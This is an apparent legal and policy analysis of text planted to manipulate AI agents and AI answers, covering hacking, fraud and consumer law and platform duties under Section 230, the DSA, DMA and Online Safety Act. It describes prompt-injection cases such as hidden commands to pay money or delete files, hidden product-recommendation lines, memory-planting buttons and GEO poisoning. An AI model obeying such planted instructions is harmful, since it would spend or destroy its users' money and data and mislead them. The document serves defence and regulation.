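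Developers train agents to distrust instructions in outside text, but this defence works badly for skills, since an agent has to follow a skill's instructions to use it. A registry that distributes skills and other packages can delay a release for inspection, compare it with the previous version, and warn everyone who has downloaded a bad copy. One inspection can protect thousands of users who would find it hard to check the file themselves. In the Fable 5.1 results, adaptive attackers did best in coding, and coding agents install packages most often, which strengthens the case for inspection by the registry. Inspection will still miss some harmful packages, so developers have to limit what an installed package can reach.

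These costs support the following division of work:

| Where the text is | Work for the platform | Work for the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | Strip hidden text from all posts; treat planted praise as spam, using account histories | Restrict payments, messages and deletions after an agent has read comments; tell the user when a recommendation rests on a single post |
| Operator's own page | Search engines demote or drop deceptive pages; hosts step in for fraud and similarly serious abuse | Carry the main responsibility, on the assumption that any page may be hostile |
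| Registry package | Inspect the raw file before release; block harmful versions and warn people who installed them | Limit the files, passwords and network connections that a package can use |

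## Whether planting such instructions is against the law

A platform's duties often depend on whether the content it carries is illegal. Most of the relevant laws on hacking, fraud and advertising are older than AI agents, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to planted text. Whether such text is illegal depends largely on what its author wants the machine to do. A hidden command to send money or delete files is probably illegal in the US and the UK, though prosecutors would face some untested arguments. A hidden request for a product recommendation is harder to classify, and a notice asking AI systems to stay out is normally lawful.

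SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a judge in Connecticut called the instructions Elliott hid in a lawsuit "serious litigation abuse". The case gives little guidance on ordinary web pages, because a court's power over its own proceedings doesn't extend to them. The law firm Kilpatrick suggests that people who plant such text could also face claims for fraud, unfair competition, misuse of trade secrets or unlawful computer access, but no US court appears to have decided such a claim.

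### A hidden command to send money or delete files

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) applied it to prompt injection in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference. They concentrate on users who type manipulative prompts directly into a model, and conclude that liability is less certain for someone who writes text planted for a model to find.

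One part of the CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access one has, and obtaining information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database to sell what he found had not broken this part of the law, because he was allowed to use the database and his purpose did not matter. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

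Someone who plants a command on a web page never tries to access the victim's computer. The victim's own agent reads the page and opens the victim's files with the victim's permission. Khanna concludes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that an attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access. The separate fraud offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has the same gap because it also requires unauthorized access.

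Albert and colleagues suggest getting round this by treating the innocent user as a tool that the attacker used to gain access. They call the theory novel and are not sure a court would accept it. In a criminal case, prosecutors could also rely on a general federal rule that someone who wilfully causes another person to commit a criminal act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. That rule would not help a company bringing a private lawsuit.

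A recent appeal ruling makes it harder to treat the agent as the intruder. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop for users, for sending its assistant to Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person" and held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. If courts took the same view of a hijacked agent, they would have to decide whether the intruder was the user, who had permission to access the computer, or the person who planted the instructions, who never accessed it directly. But the judges limited their ruling to the facts of the case and did not address planted commands.

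Another part of the CFAA fits commands to delete files much better. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. The person who planted the command doesn't need to have accessed anything. The statute defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and deleting someone's files clearly qualifies. Even a temporary disruption can be enough. Albert and colleagues cite *Pulte Homes*, in which an appeals court accepted that a union's flood of messages would count as damage if it reduced a company's ability to use its phones and email.

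Stealing information usually does not count as damage, because the original data stays intact and available. A payment that leaves the victim's computer working normally probably does not count either. A case over an instruction to email private files must therefore rely on the access rules, despite their difficulties.

Even in a deletion case, a defendant could argue that an English sentence on a web page is not a "command", or that the victim's agent transmitted it by fetching the page. Albert and colleagues describe a hearing in which Boston's transit authority tried to use this provision against students who planned a conference talk on riding the subway for free. The judge thought the law probably did not count speaking to an audience as transmission, but the case settled without a written opinion on the point. This view helps an attacker only a little, because a hidden line addressed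 to software is closer to a technical command than a talk is.

Commentators disagree about how much these doubts matter. The legal scholar Ido Kilovaty argued in Lawfare in May 2024 that manipulating an AI system through prompt injection is a cybercrime. Albert and colleagues think that a reasonable case exists, even for planted text, but that courts could read the statute more narrowly. Khanna wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's purposes. That change would cover stolen files, but unless it required harm, it could also criminalize writing a harmless joke.

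For commands to send money, the federal wire fraud statute may be more useful than the CFAA. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception through interstate electronic communications, and it doesn't require the scheme to succeed. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found fits well, because whoever wrote it made up a licence requirement to collect $3. An order to transfer $5,000 is a harder case, since it may contain no false statement. A prosecutor could argue that the author deceived the victim by disguising the order as part of the user's task.

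The deception must also be material, meaning capable of influencing its target's decision. Materiality is easy to show if a person approves the payment after reading the agent's false explanation. If the agent pays without asking, the defence can argue that no human was deceived. No US court appears to have resolved this question for an AI agent reading planted text.

In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 explicitly covers false representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, even if no human is involved. The prosecution must still prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss.

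The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also avoids some of the CFAA's difficulties. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Section 3 sets out a more serious offence, which covers unauthorized acts done with intent to impair a computer or its data, or with recklessness about whether they will do so. For this offence, doing an act includes causing an act to be done, which seems to describe a planted deletion command quite well.

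Legal disputes over planted instructions will probably centre on consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court reasoned that anyone who runs an email server normally consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the server. By the same reasoning, people who send an agent to a web page consent to its reading the page, but not to its following an instruction there to delete their files. No British court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI agent.

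### A hidden line asking for a recommendation

Suppose a shop's page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend its coffee machine. The line might change a single answer, but it takes no money and destroys no data, so a claim of computer damage would be weak. Consumer law is more promising, although it centers on whether a person was misled, and the person here sees only the assistant's answer.

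In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. If an AI assistant obeys a seller's planted instruction, the shopper sees what looks like an independent recommendation and doesn't learn that the seller asked for it. The FTC could treat that concealment as deceptive. The seller would reply that it made no claim to the shopper and that another company's product wrote the answer.

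The FTC could instead call the hidden line unfair. It would have to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Shoppers can hardly avoid an instruction they can't see, and a small loss to many people can add up to a substantial injury. But the FTC would need evidence that the line had changed recommendations or was likely to, and a crude command may have no effect on current models.

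The FTC would have an easier case against the "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Their misleading label is aimed at people, so the FTC wouldn't need to prove that deceiving an assistant amounts to deceiving its user.

Visible fake praise is even easier to challenge under existing law. The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and allows civil penalties for knowing violations. A seller who published the imitation reviews from Jin and colleagues' experiment would risk breaking this rule whether or not an AI system read them. The rule probably doesn't cover the hidden line about the coffee machine, because the line doesn't claim to describe anyone's experience. It also doesn't seem to cover a company that openly ranks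 itself first on its own blog, though false claims in the ranking could still be deceptive under Section 5.

It is also unclear whether the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits such instructions. The directive bars traders from deceiving the average consumer in a way likely to change a purchasing decision, and its list of practices that are always unfair includes posting or commissioning false consumer reviews. It also bans, more broadly, conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' behaviour materially. That could cover the hidden line, since an honest shop has no need to give secret instructions to its customers' assistants. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), from the European consumers' organization, calls the directive a "safety net" beneath narrower digital laws but argues that it urgently needs reworking. The EU's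 Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether deceiving an assistant counts as deceiving its user.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* came out of a project that ran from 2022 to 2025. The principles under discussion in 2023 included protecting digital assistants from manipulation. The institute is an independent non-profit, so even an express ban in its model rules would bind nobody until a legislature adopted it.

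According to an account of the institute's webinar on the model rules, the rules treat digital assistants as tools rather than agents. This supports the consumer's side of the argument, because secretly interfering with a tool that a shopper uses to compare products resembles tampering with the shopper's own comparison. The same view of AI assistants made the CFAA harder to use in Amazon's case, but here it connects the seller's conduct more closely to the consumer.

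### China's response to GEO "poisoning"

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights programme of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed companies that manipulate AI answers. National Business Daily's *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (2026) reports that such companies paid as little as a dozen or so yuan apiece for low-quality or false articles and spread them across small websites and social media accounts. In one case from the programme, AI services recommended a smart wristband that did not exist.

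The trade continued after the publicity. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of the service. Sellers now advertised "source management" and more accurate brand recognition, where they had once promised to make a model recommend a product.

China already has laws that apply. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), by Nankai University competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, explains that truthful GEO is lawful even when a company repeats its message many times. Inventing rankings, scores or expert tests can break the Advertising Law or the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. For false advertising, regulators don't necessarily have to prove that an AI system cited the material or that a customer believed it.

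Chen and Zhu distinguish this from a claim that a company used technical means to disrupt an AI service. A model that repeats a false ranking may still be working normally in the legal sense, so the disruption claim needs separate proof of interference. Because a model's answers vary, Chen and Zhu recommend combining repeated tests over time with publishing logs instead of relying on one screenshot. Cases are harder when a company floods the web with selected facts, none clearly false, that together create a misleading impression.

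According to Chen and Zhu, a business that orders false rankings should normally bear most of the responsibility, but an agency that knowingly produces them can be liable too. They would neither hold an AI provider automatically liable for citing bad material nor excuse it entirely on the grounds that its technology is neutral. Regulators could then act against the content's author without first deciding whether the model should have resisted the manipulation.

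China also had voluntary GEO standards by October, covering manipulation, the measurement of AI visibility, and agencies' contracts and prices (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). Voluntary standards can help an honest client choose an agency, but they don't create an offence. An article on the Sina portal (2026) also mentions a security warning from the Ministry of State Security and a Shanghai police case over AI-assisted smears of a carmaker. An independent blogger wrote the article, so it is only weak evidence of how the authorities are using the law.

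### A notice telling AI systems to stay out

A notice such as "AI systems may not read or train on this page" is normally lawful even if visitors can't see it, because it states the owner's wishes without interfering with the reader's computer. That doesn't mean an AI company has to obey it, and US hacking law gives the owner little help if the company doesn't.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not access "without authorization". Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned an agent working inside customers' accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its assistant away, and Perplexity got round the block by not sending an identifying label, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party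 Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts, but the appeals court cancelled the district court's injunction on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place in September.

When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court considered only the CFAA and a similar California law, at an early stage of the case, and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that site owners now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, sees a risk in relying on terms of service too, because people could incur legal liability by visiting ordinary sites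 without checking the terms. A hidden notice would also make a poor contract, since users can't easily agree to terms they never see.

European copyright law gives some notices more force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has appropriately reserved that right, such as by machine-readable means. A platform that removed such a notice could therefore weaken the page author's legal position. Consumers who use shopping agents have a competing interest, and an early proposal from the European Law Institute's project would have stopped traders from designing their sites to keep out consumers' digital assistants.

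The owner's position changes when the text tries to punish a visitor. No court appears to have ruled on the defensive texts below, so these are the likeliest outcomes under the CFAA's wording:

| Text | Likely position | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Request not to read or train | Lawful | It leaves the visitor's system alone |
| Order to return random numbers | Probably lawful if it spoils one answer | Lasting harm to a model would be riskier |
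| Maze of generated pages | Probably lawful if the crawler can leave | An attempt to overload the crawler could count as damage |
| Prompt that makes an intruding agent stop | Probably lawful on the owner's own account | The intruder had no permission to be there |
| Order to delete the visitor's files | Probably unlawful | The owner has no authority over those files |

Tracebit's protective prompts, described by Schneier on Security, belong in the fourth row because they destroy nothing. An owner's anger at scrapers would be a poor defence for planting a command to delete files, because the CFAA has no exception for retaliation and the agent that reads the command may belong to a visitor who has never scraped anything.

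Intent would still matter. A site owner might say that such a command was only a scare tactic and that any competent model would ignore it. Under the CFAA's transmission offence, prosecutors must prove that the owner intended damage, though they can charge an attempt even if the command fails. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers recklessness, so the defence would be weaker for an owner who published the command knowing that some agents might obey it.

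## What the law lets platforms remove and when it obliges them to act

A platform can usually remove text planted to manipulate machines without showing that its author broke the law. In the US, it can also leave most such text up with little legal risk. The EU lets platforms enforce their own rules but requires them to publish those rules, explain their decisions and, in many cases, hear complaints. The largest services in the EU must also look for risks before anyone reports them. British law concentrates on illegal content, and its wording is hard to apply to text that people never see.

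### Leaving text up in the United States

The first protection in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, subsection (c)(1), stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For example, a search engine might lead a coding agent to the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, and the agent might pay for the licence. If the agent's owner sued the search engine for listing the page, the claim would probably fail.

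This protection does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and it covers only other people's information. A search engine that lists Saxton's bin page displays the site owner's words, but an assistant that tells a resident the subscription is free has written its own sentence, so its maker may count as a provider of that content. Courts have not settled whether (c)(1) covers answers written by AI, so a company that runs both a search engine and an assistant can't assume the same protection for both.

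Subsection (c)(1) also makes it hard for a state to order platforms to search for planted text. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), decided in July, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that Section 230 overrides a requirement in a Texas law known as H.B. 18. Certain social media services had to monitor and filter what known minors could see, including material that promotes self-harm or drug abuse. The court was reviewing a preliminary order and did not rule on the constitutional arguments, but a state law that made platforms filter out hidden commands would probably meet the same objection.

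### Removing text, and supplying tools to filter it

Subsection (c)(2) protects services that restrict access to material, and it has two parts. Under (c)(2)(A), a service is not liable for restricting access in good faith to material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Under (c)(2)(B), a service is not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict access to it. (The statute on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, has a wrong cross-reference in (B), which courts read as pointing to the list in (A).)

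A forum that deletes a comment for everyone would rely on (A). A company that sells a filter that strips hidden text from pages before a customer's agent reads them would rely on (B), which does not mention good faith.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, gave the makers of filters broad freedom in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos, games and music in exchange for viewing advertisements as they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and, according to Zango, blocked them even when a user clicked to allow them. The court held that Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects companies that supply filtering software as well as websites that carry content. It reasoned that a dissatisfied customer could uninstall the filter and buy a less restrictive one. The statutory definition it applied covers software that filters, picks,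 analyzes or digests content, which seems to describe AI assistants too.

Zango had given up the argument that its software was not "objectionable", so the judges did not decide what that word covers. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried about abuse. He imagined a browser that secretly removed sites from search results if they criticised its maker or favoured competitors. Users who did not know about the filter would have no reason to switch browsers. The same worry applies to an assistant that silently discards parts of a page, though telling the user would address much of that worry.

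Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit took up Fisher's warning in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold security software. In late 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. The court held, by two votes to one, that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company objects to for anti-competitive reasons, and that Enigma's allegation was enough for the case to proceed. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had written no exception for competitors.

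The same opinion helps platforms that have no such motive. Enigma wanted the court to limit "objectionable" material to sexual or violent content. The judges refused because they thought Congress probably meant the term to cover unwanted content it could not foresee in the 1990s. They also said spam, malware and adware could fairly count. Planted commands fit the description of unwanted and unforeseen content well, though no court appears to have ruled on them.

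Enigma matters most to companies that run a search engine or code host and also sell an AI assistant. If Google delisted a rival's page because a hidden line on it told assistants to prefer the rival's product, the rival could allege that Google was protecting Gemini. The allegation would be less convincing if Google had published its rule beforehand and delisted its own business partners for the same thing.

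A company that loses immunity can still win the case. *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts how a trial court dismissed Enigma's claims again in 2021, this time on their merits. The Ninth Circuit revived most of them in 2023. A press release from Enigma Software Group (2023) quotes the majority's view that when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", that is closer to a factual statement than an opinion. A platform that labels planted text should therefore prefer a description it can prove, such as "this page contains text hidden from visitors", which is much easier to defend than "this page is malicious".

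### A search engine that delisted a spammer

The closest American precedent for action against GEO is a dispute over ordinary search optimization, *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The plaintiff was a publisher that helped clients rank higher in search results. A Google analyst had examined more than 350 websites connected with the company and found widespread breaches of Google's guidelines. In September 2014, Google removed all of e-ventures' sites from its results.

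e-ventures claimed that Google was really protecting its advertising revenue, since a business that ranks well for free has less need to buy advertisements. The timing gave the claim some support. In August Google had merely demoted some of the sites. It removed everything in September, on the day an anonymous informant sent it a list of e-ventures' customers. On the other side, e-ventures' own consultant had called the sites spam, and the company had admitted that one of them contained 46,000 press releases copied from elsewhere.

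Judge Magnuson thought spam was plainly objectionable under (c)(2)(A), but he would not grant Google immunity without a trial because the evidence left its good faith in doubt. He also rejected Google's argument that (c)(1) protects any decision a publisher makes about what to carry, whatever the motive, because it would make the good-faith requirement in (c)(2) redundant. Other courts have accepted that argument, including one that dismissed a suit over Facebook's removal of a Sikh group's content, so a platform's protection may depend on where the author sues.

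Google still won, on First Amendment grounds. The judge compared its decisions about ranking and removal to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories, which the Constitution protects whether they are fair or unfair. The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but the case shows why a search engine should record which rule a page broke, who decided and when. Such records might have spared Google the argument about the customer list.

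### What *Moody* protects and leaves open

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to give users reasons for removals. The Texas law prohibits "censoring" users because of their viewpoint, and defines censoring to include demotion and labels as well as deletion. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws.

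The majority reasoned that a platform that selects and ranks other people's posts is producing an expressive work, much as a parade organizer does. Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage qualify, even though both carry almost everything users submit. A state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of viewpoints. This gives a forum or social network strong protection when it removes or demotes posts containing planted text in its main feed.

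The Court, however, sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. The associations had challenged each law as a whole, so judges had to weigh all of its applications, but the lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds. The majority did not decide how the laws affect services such as direct messaging, or whether the duty to give reasons is too great a burden. The appeals court in the Florida case had thought it was, because a platform may make millions of decisions a day, while the appeals court in the Texas case had thought platforms needed only to expand their existing complaint systems.

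Commentators disagree about the reach of the ruling. McBrien (2024), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that the Court treated only a fairly small group of decisions as expression, those that enforce a platform's content guidelines. On that reading, a forum with a written rule against hidden commands is in a stronger legal position than one whose ranking software demotes them for unwritten reasons. News/Media Alliance's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* notes that Justice Barrett also wanted courts to examine each function separately.

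Web hosts have the weakest claim to be editors, because they store customers' sites without arranging them into a feed, and few visitors know which company hosts a site. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court once let a state compel a shopping centre to admit students with leaflets and petitions, so some private property owners have to accommodate other people's speech. A host that takes down a fraudulent page can still rely on its contract with the customer and on (c)(2)(A), so it seldom needs the constitutional argument.

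The orders blocking both state laws remained in place after the ruling, according to *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024). The Texas case was still before the trial court in August 2025, when NetChoice and CCIA filed their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). No final decision on either law appears to have followed, and a large platform should confirm this before relying on it. Even if the Texas law took effect, a platform's ban on hidden commands would probably still be lawful, because it would apply to every author regardless of opinion. A rule against propaganda written for AI systems, such as the Pravda network's articles, would be much more open to legal challenge.

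### The EU's Digital Services Act, step by step

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It places some duties on all intermediaries and adds further duties for hosts, then for online platforms (hosts that spread users' content to the public), then for the largest services. Suppose a forum finds a comment recommending Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant, with a hidden instruction for AI assistants to repeat the recommendation.

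The forum first has to know whether its response counts as content moderation. Article 3 of the DSA defines the term as activity, automated or not, aimed at detecting and dealing with content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This includes demotion, removal and account suspension, so the forum can't avoid the DSA by quietly moving the comment down the page. Removing only the hidden line would probably count too if the forum did it because the line broke a rule. Software that rejects all invisible formatting is harder to classify because it doesn't assess individual comments.

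**Clear terms (Article 14).** A service must state in its terms, in clear and unambiguous language, what restrictions it places on users' content and how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. It must enforce the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. A forum whose terms prohibit only "spam" might still justify removing the comment, but a term that mentions hidden text would be safer. Article 14 would also make a permanent ban for a harmless joke hard to defend.

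**Notices (Article 16).** Every host, of any size, must have an electronic channel through which anyone can report illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. For hidden text, a web address may not be enough, because a moderator who opens the page won't see the text. A useful reporting form would also include a field for the text's location in the page's code.

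A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. A notice gives it this knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A hidden command to transfer money to a stranger might meet that test, but the line about Sol Azteca probably would not, because the law on hidden recommendations is unsettled. The forum may remove the line under its own terms, but the notice alone is unlikely to oblige it to.

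The DSA does not require platforms to monitor everything they store. A forum that voluntarily scans for hidden text, in good faith and diligently, does not lose its protection from liability merely for scanning.

Under Article 17, a host that removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, must tell the affected user why if it has the user's electronic contact details. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law it rests on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Users must therefore be told about demotions, which they would not otherwise see.

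The duty to explain has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". An agency that posted the Sol Azteca comment from 500 fake accounts would get no explanation, so it would learn less about how to avoid detection next time. The exception would not cover a single comment from a real customer or a blogger's trap for AI scrapers.

Article 20 requires online platforms to let users contest decisions free of charge for at least six months after they are made. People who reported content can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from this duty unless they have enough users to count as very large, but they must still provide notices, reasons and clear terms.

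These steps suit a forum or a package registry better than a search engine. Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosts, and whether a search engine counts as a host under the DSA depends on a case-by-case technical assessment. An ordinary web host has to give reasons, but Article 20 usually doesn't apply to it because it stores content for customers without itself spreading it to the public.

### When manipulated AI answers become a systemic risk

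Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them. Such a service must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

The DSA's list of systemic risks covers the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights (including consumer protection), elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. It doesn't list manipulation of AI answers separately, but Article 34 also requires the largest services to analyse how "intentional manipulation" of their service, including fake or automated use, affects the listed risks. Their assessments can therefore cover planted text that causes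 one of these harms.

Some cases easily count as systemic risks under the DSA. The Pravda network's pages could affect elections if an AI search service repeated them widely. Planted recommendations for a nonexistent supplement, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, would be a public health problem on a popular service. One invented restaurant near Austin or a reporter's invented hot-dog championship would not be a systemic risk. The DSA doesn't set a number of misleading answers at which manipulation becomes systemic, so a service would have to judge this from the scale of the practice, the seriousness of the harm and the number of people who rely on the answers.

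AI search is now clearly within the scheme. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. All three have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is somewhat unclear whether the designation also covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, though a planted memory could bias those too.

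Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been on the list since April 2023, so the same duties apply to the AI answers built into their results. The August decision did not cover Perplexity, Claude or Google's separate Gemini app. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total at 28 designated services.

The choice of both Reddit and ChatGPT on the same day helps anyone worried about planted comments, because AI research agents often draw on Reddit. Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, so Reddit may have to consider comments written to mislead someone else's AI system. OpenAI would have to consider the same comments as a way of manipulating ChatGPT's answers. Neither company could dismiss the risk as the other's responsibility, though the DSA does not specify how they should divide the work.

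### Google's spam rule and the Digital Markets Act

In Europe, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) also limits how a dominant search engine can demote businesses. The act regulates "gatekeepers", the large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It requires Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to publishers in its search results.

The conflict arose over Google's site reputation abuse policy of March 2024, which targets pages that third parties place on a trusted website to exploit its ranking. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the example of a respected medical site with a page promoting online casinos. The tactic resembles planting praise on a site that AI systems treat as reliable. News publishers objected that Google was also penalizing sponsored sections and product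 reviews, which are normal sources of income for them.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affected a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to make money. Google called the investigation misguided but offered changes in May 2026. It had good reason to settle, because the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA. In July the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million over its app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Those cases were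 separate from the anti-spam investigation, but they showed that the Commission was willing to fine Google under the DMA.

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) set out the new arrangement on 28 August, two days before it took effect. If a Google reviewer penalizes a section of a site under the policy, that section will rank lower or disappear from results for people searching outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The penalty has no such effect for people searching inside the area, but Google may separate the section from the rest of the site there, so that over time it ranks independently. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

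The European version may be a sensible remedy for borrowed reputation, since it removes the unfair advantage without penalizing the page further. ITIF sees the change as regulation weakening protection against spam. Neither view has much evidence yet, because nobody has published a comparison of search results inside and outside the area since August.

The Commission has also not ruled that the original policy was unlawful. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reported at the time that the Commission had not said whether the change was enough. It also reported that Google changed only the penalties its reviewers apply by hand, not the automatic systems that do most of the ranking.

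The dispute still shows that a dominant search engine would take a legal risk by acting against GEO. A rule against "content written to influence AI answers" would cover sponsored reviews, press releases and much other publicity work, and publishers could complain to the European Commission that it threatened legitimate business. A rule against text hidden from visitors would carry much less risk, since few publishers depend on hidden text for their income. Smaller search engines are not gatekeepers, so they don't face this problem.

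### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services on which users can encounter one another's content, such as forums. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that AI tools that search several websites can count as search services. Providers of both kinds of service must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. A forum must remove illegal content swiftly once it knows the content is there, while a search service must reduce the risk that people will encounter it in its results. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

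Fraud is among the Act's priority offences, which services must take particular steps to prevent, so a search service should deal with pages like the fake Python documentation. Computer misuse is not a priority offence, although content can still count as illegal if it amounts to a crime against an individual. A hidden line asking for a recommendation would rarely count as illegal, and the Act leaves platforms to handle it under their own terms.

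Many of the duties depend on people "encountering" content, which the Act defines as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. This makes the duties hard to apply to hidden text, because a person whose agent obeys an invisible command is harmed without reading the command. One could argue that people experience a text through the agent that reads it for them, or that hidden text is available to anyone who opens the page's code. No court appears to have considered either argument. A forum would take a needless risk by waiting for an answer before removing a hidden instruction to send money, because its terms can already prohibit such instructions.

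People can complain if a forum takes down their content as illegal, and website owners can complain if a search service demotes or drops their sites to comply with its duties on illegal content.

| Regime and service | What it permits | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, search engine | Demoting or delisting pages it considers spam | No general duty to look for planted text | Whether Section 230 covers its own AI answers; how courts treat a competitor's claim of bad faith |
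| US, forum | Deleting, demoting or labelling posts | No general duty to look for planted text | The fate of the Texas and Florida laws, including their duty to give reasons |
| US, host | Taking down a site in good faith or under its contract | No general duty to look for planted text | Whether the First Amendment treats a host as an editor |
| EU, search engine | Enforcing its published rules | Clear terms and proportionate enforcement; risk assessment and mitigation if designated | Whether it must accept notices and give reasons; how far the DMA limits a gatekeeper's spam rules |
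| EU, forum | Enforcing its published rules, including by demotion | A reporting channel, reasons and, unless it is small, a complaint system; risk duties if designated | When planted comments become a systemic risk |
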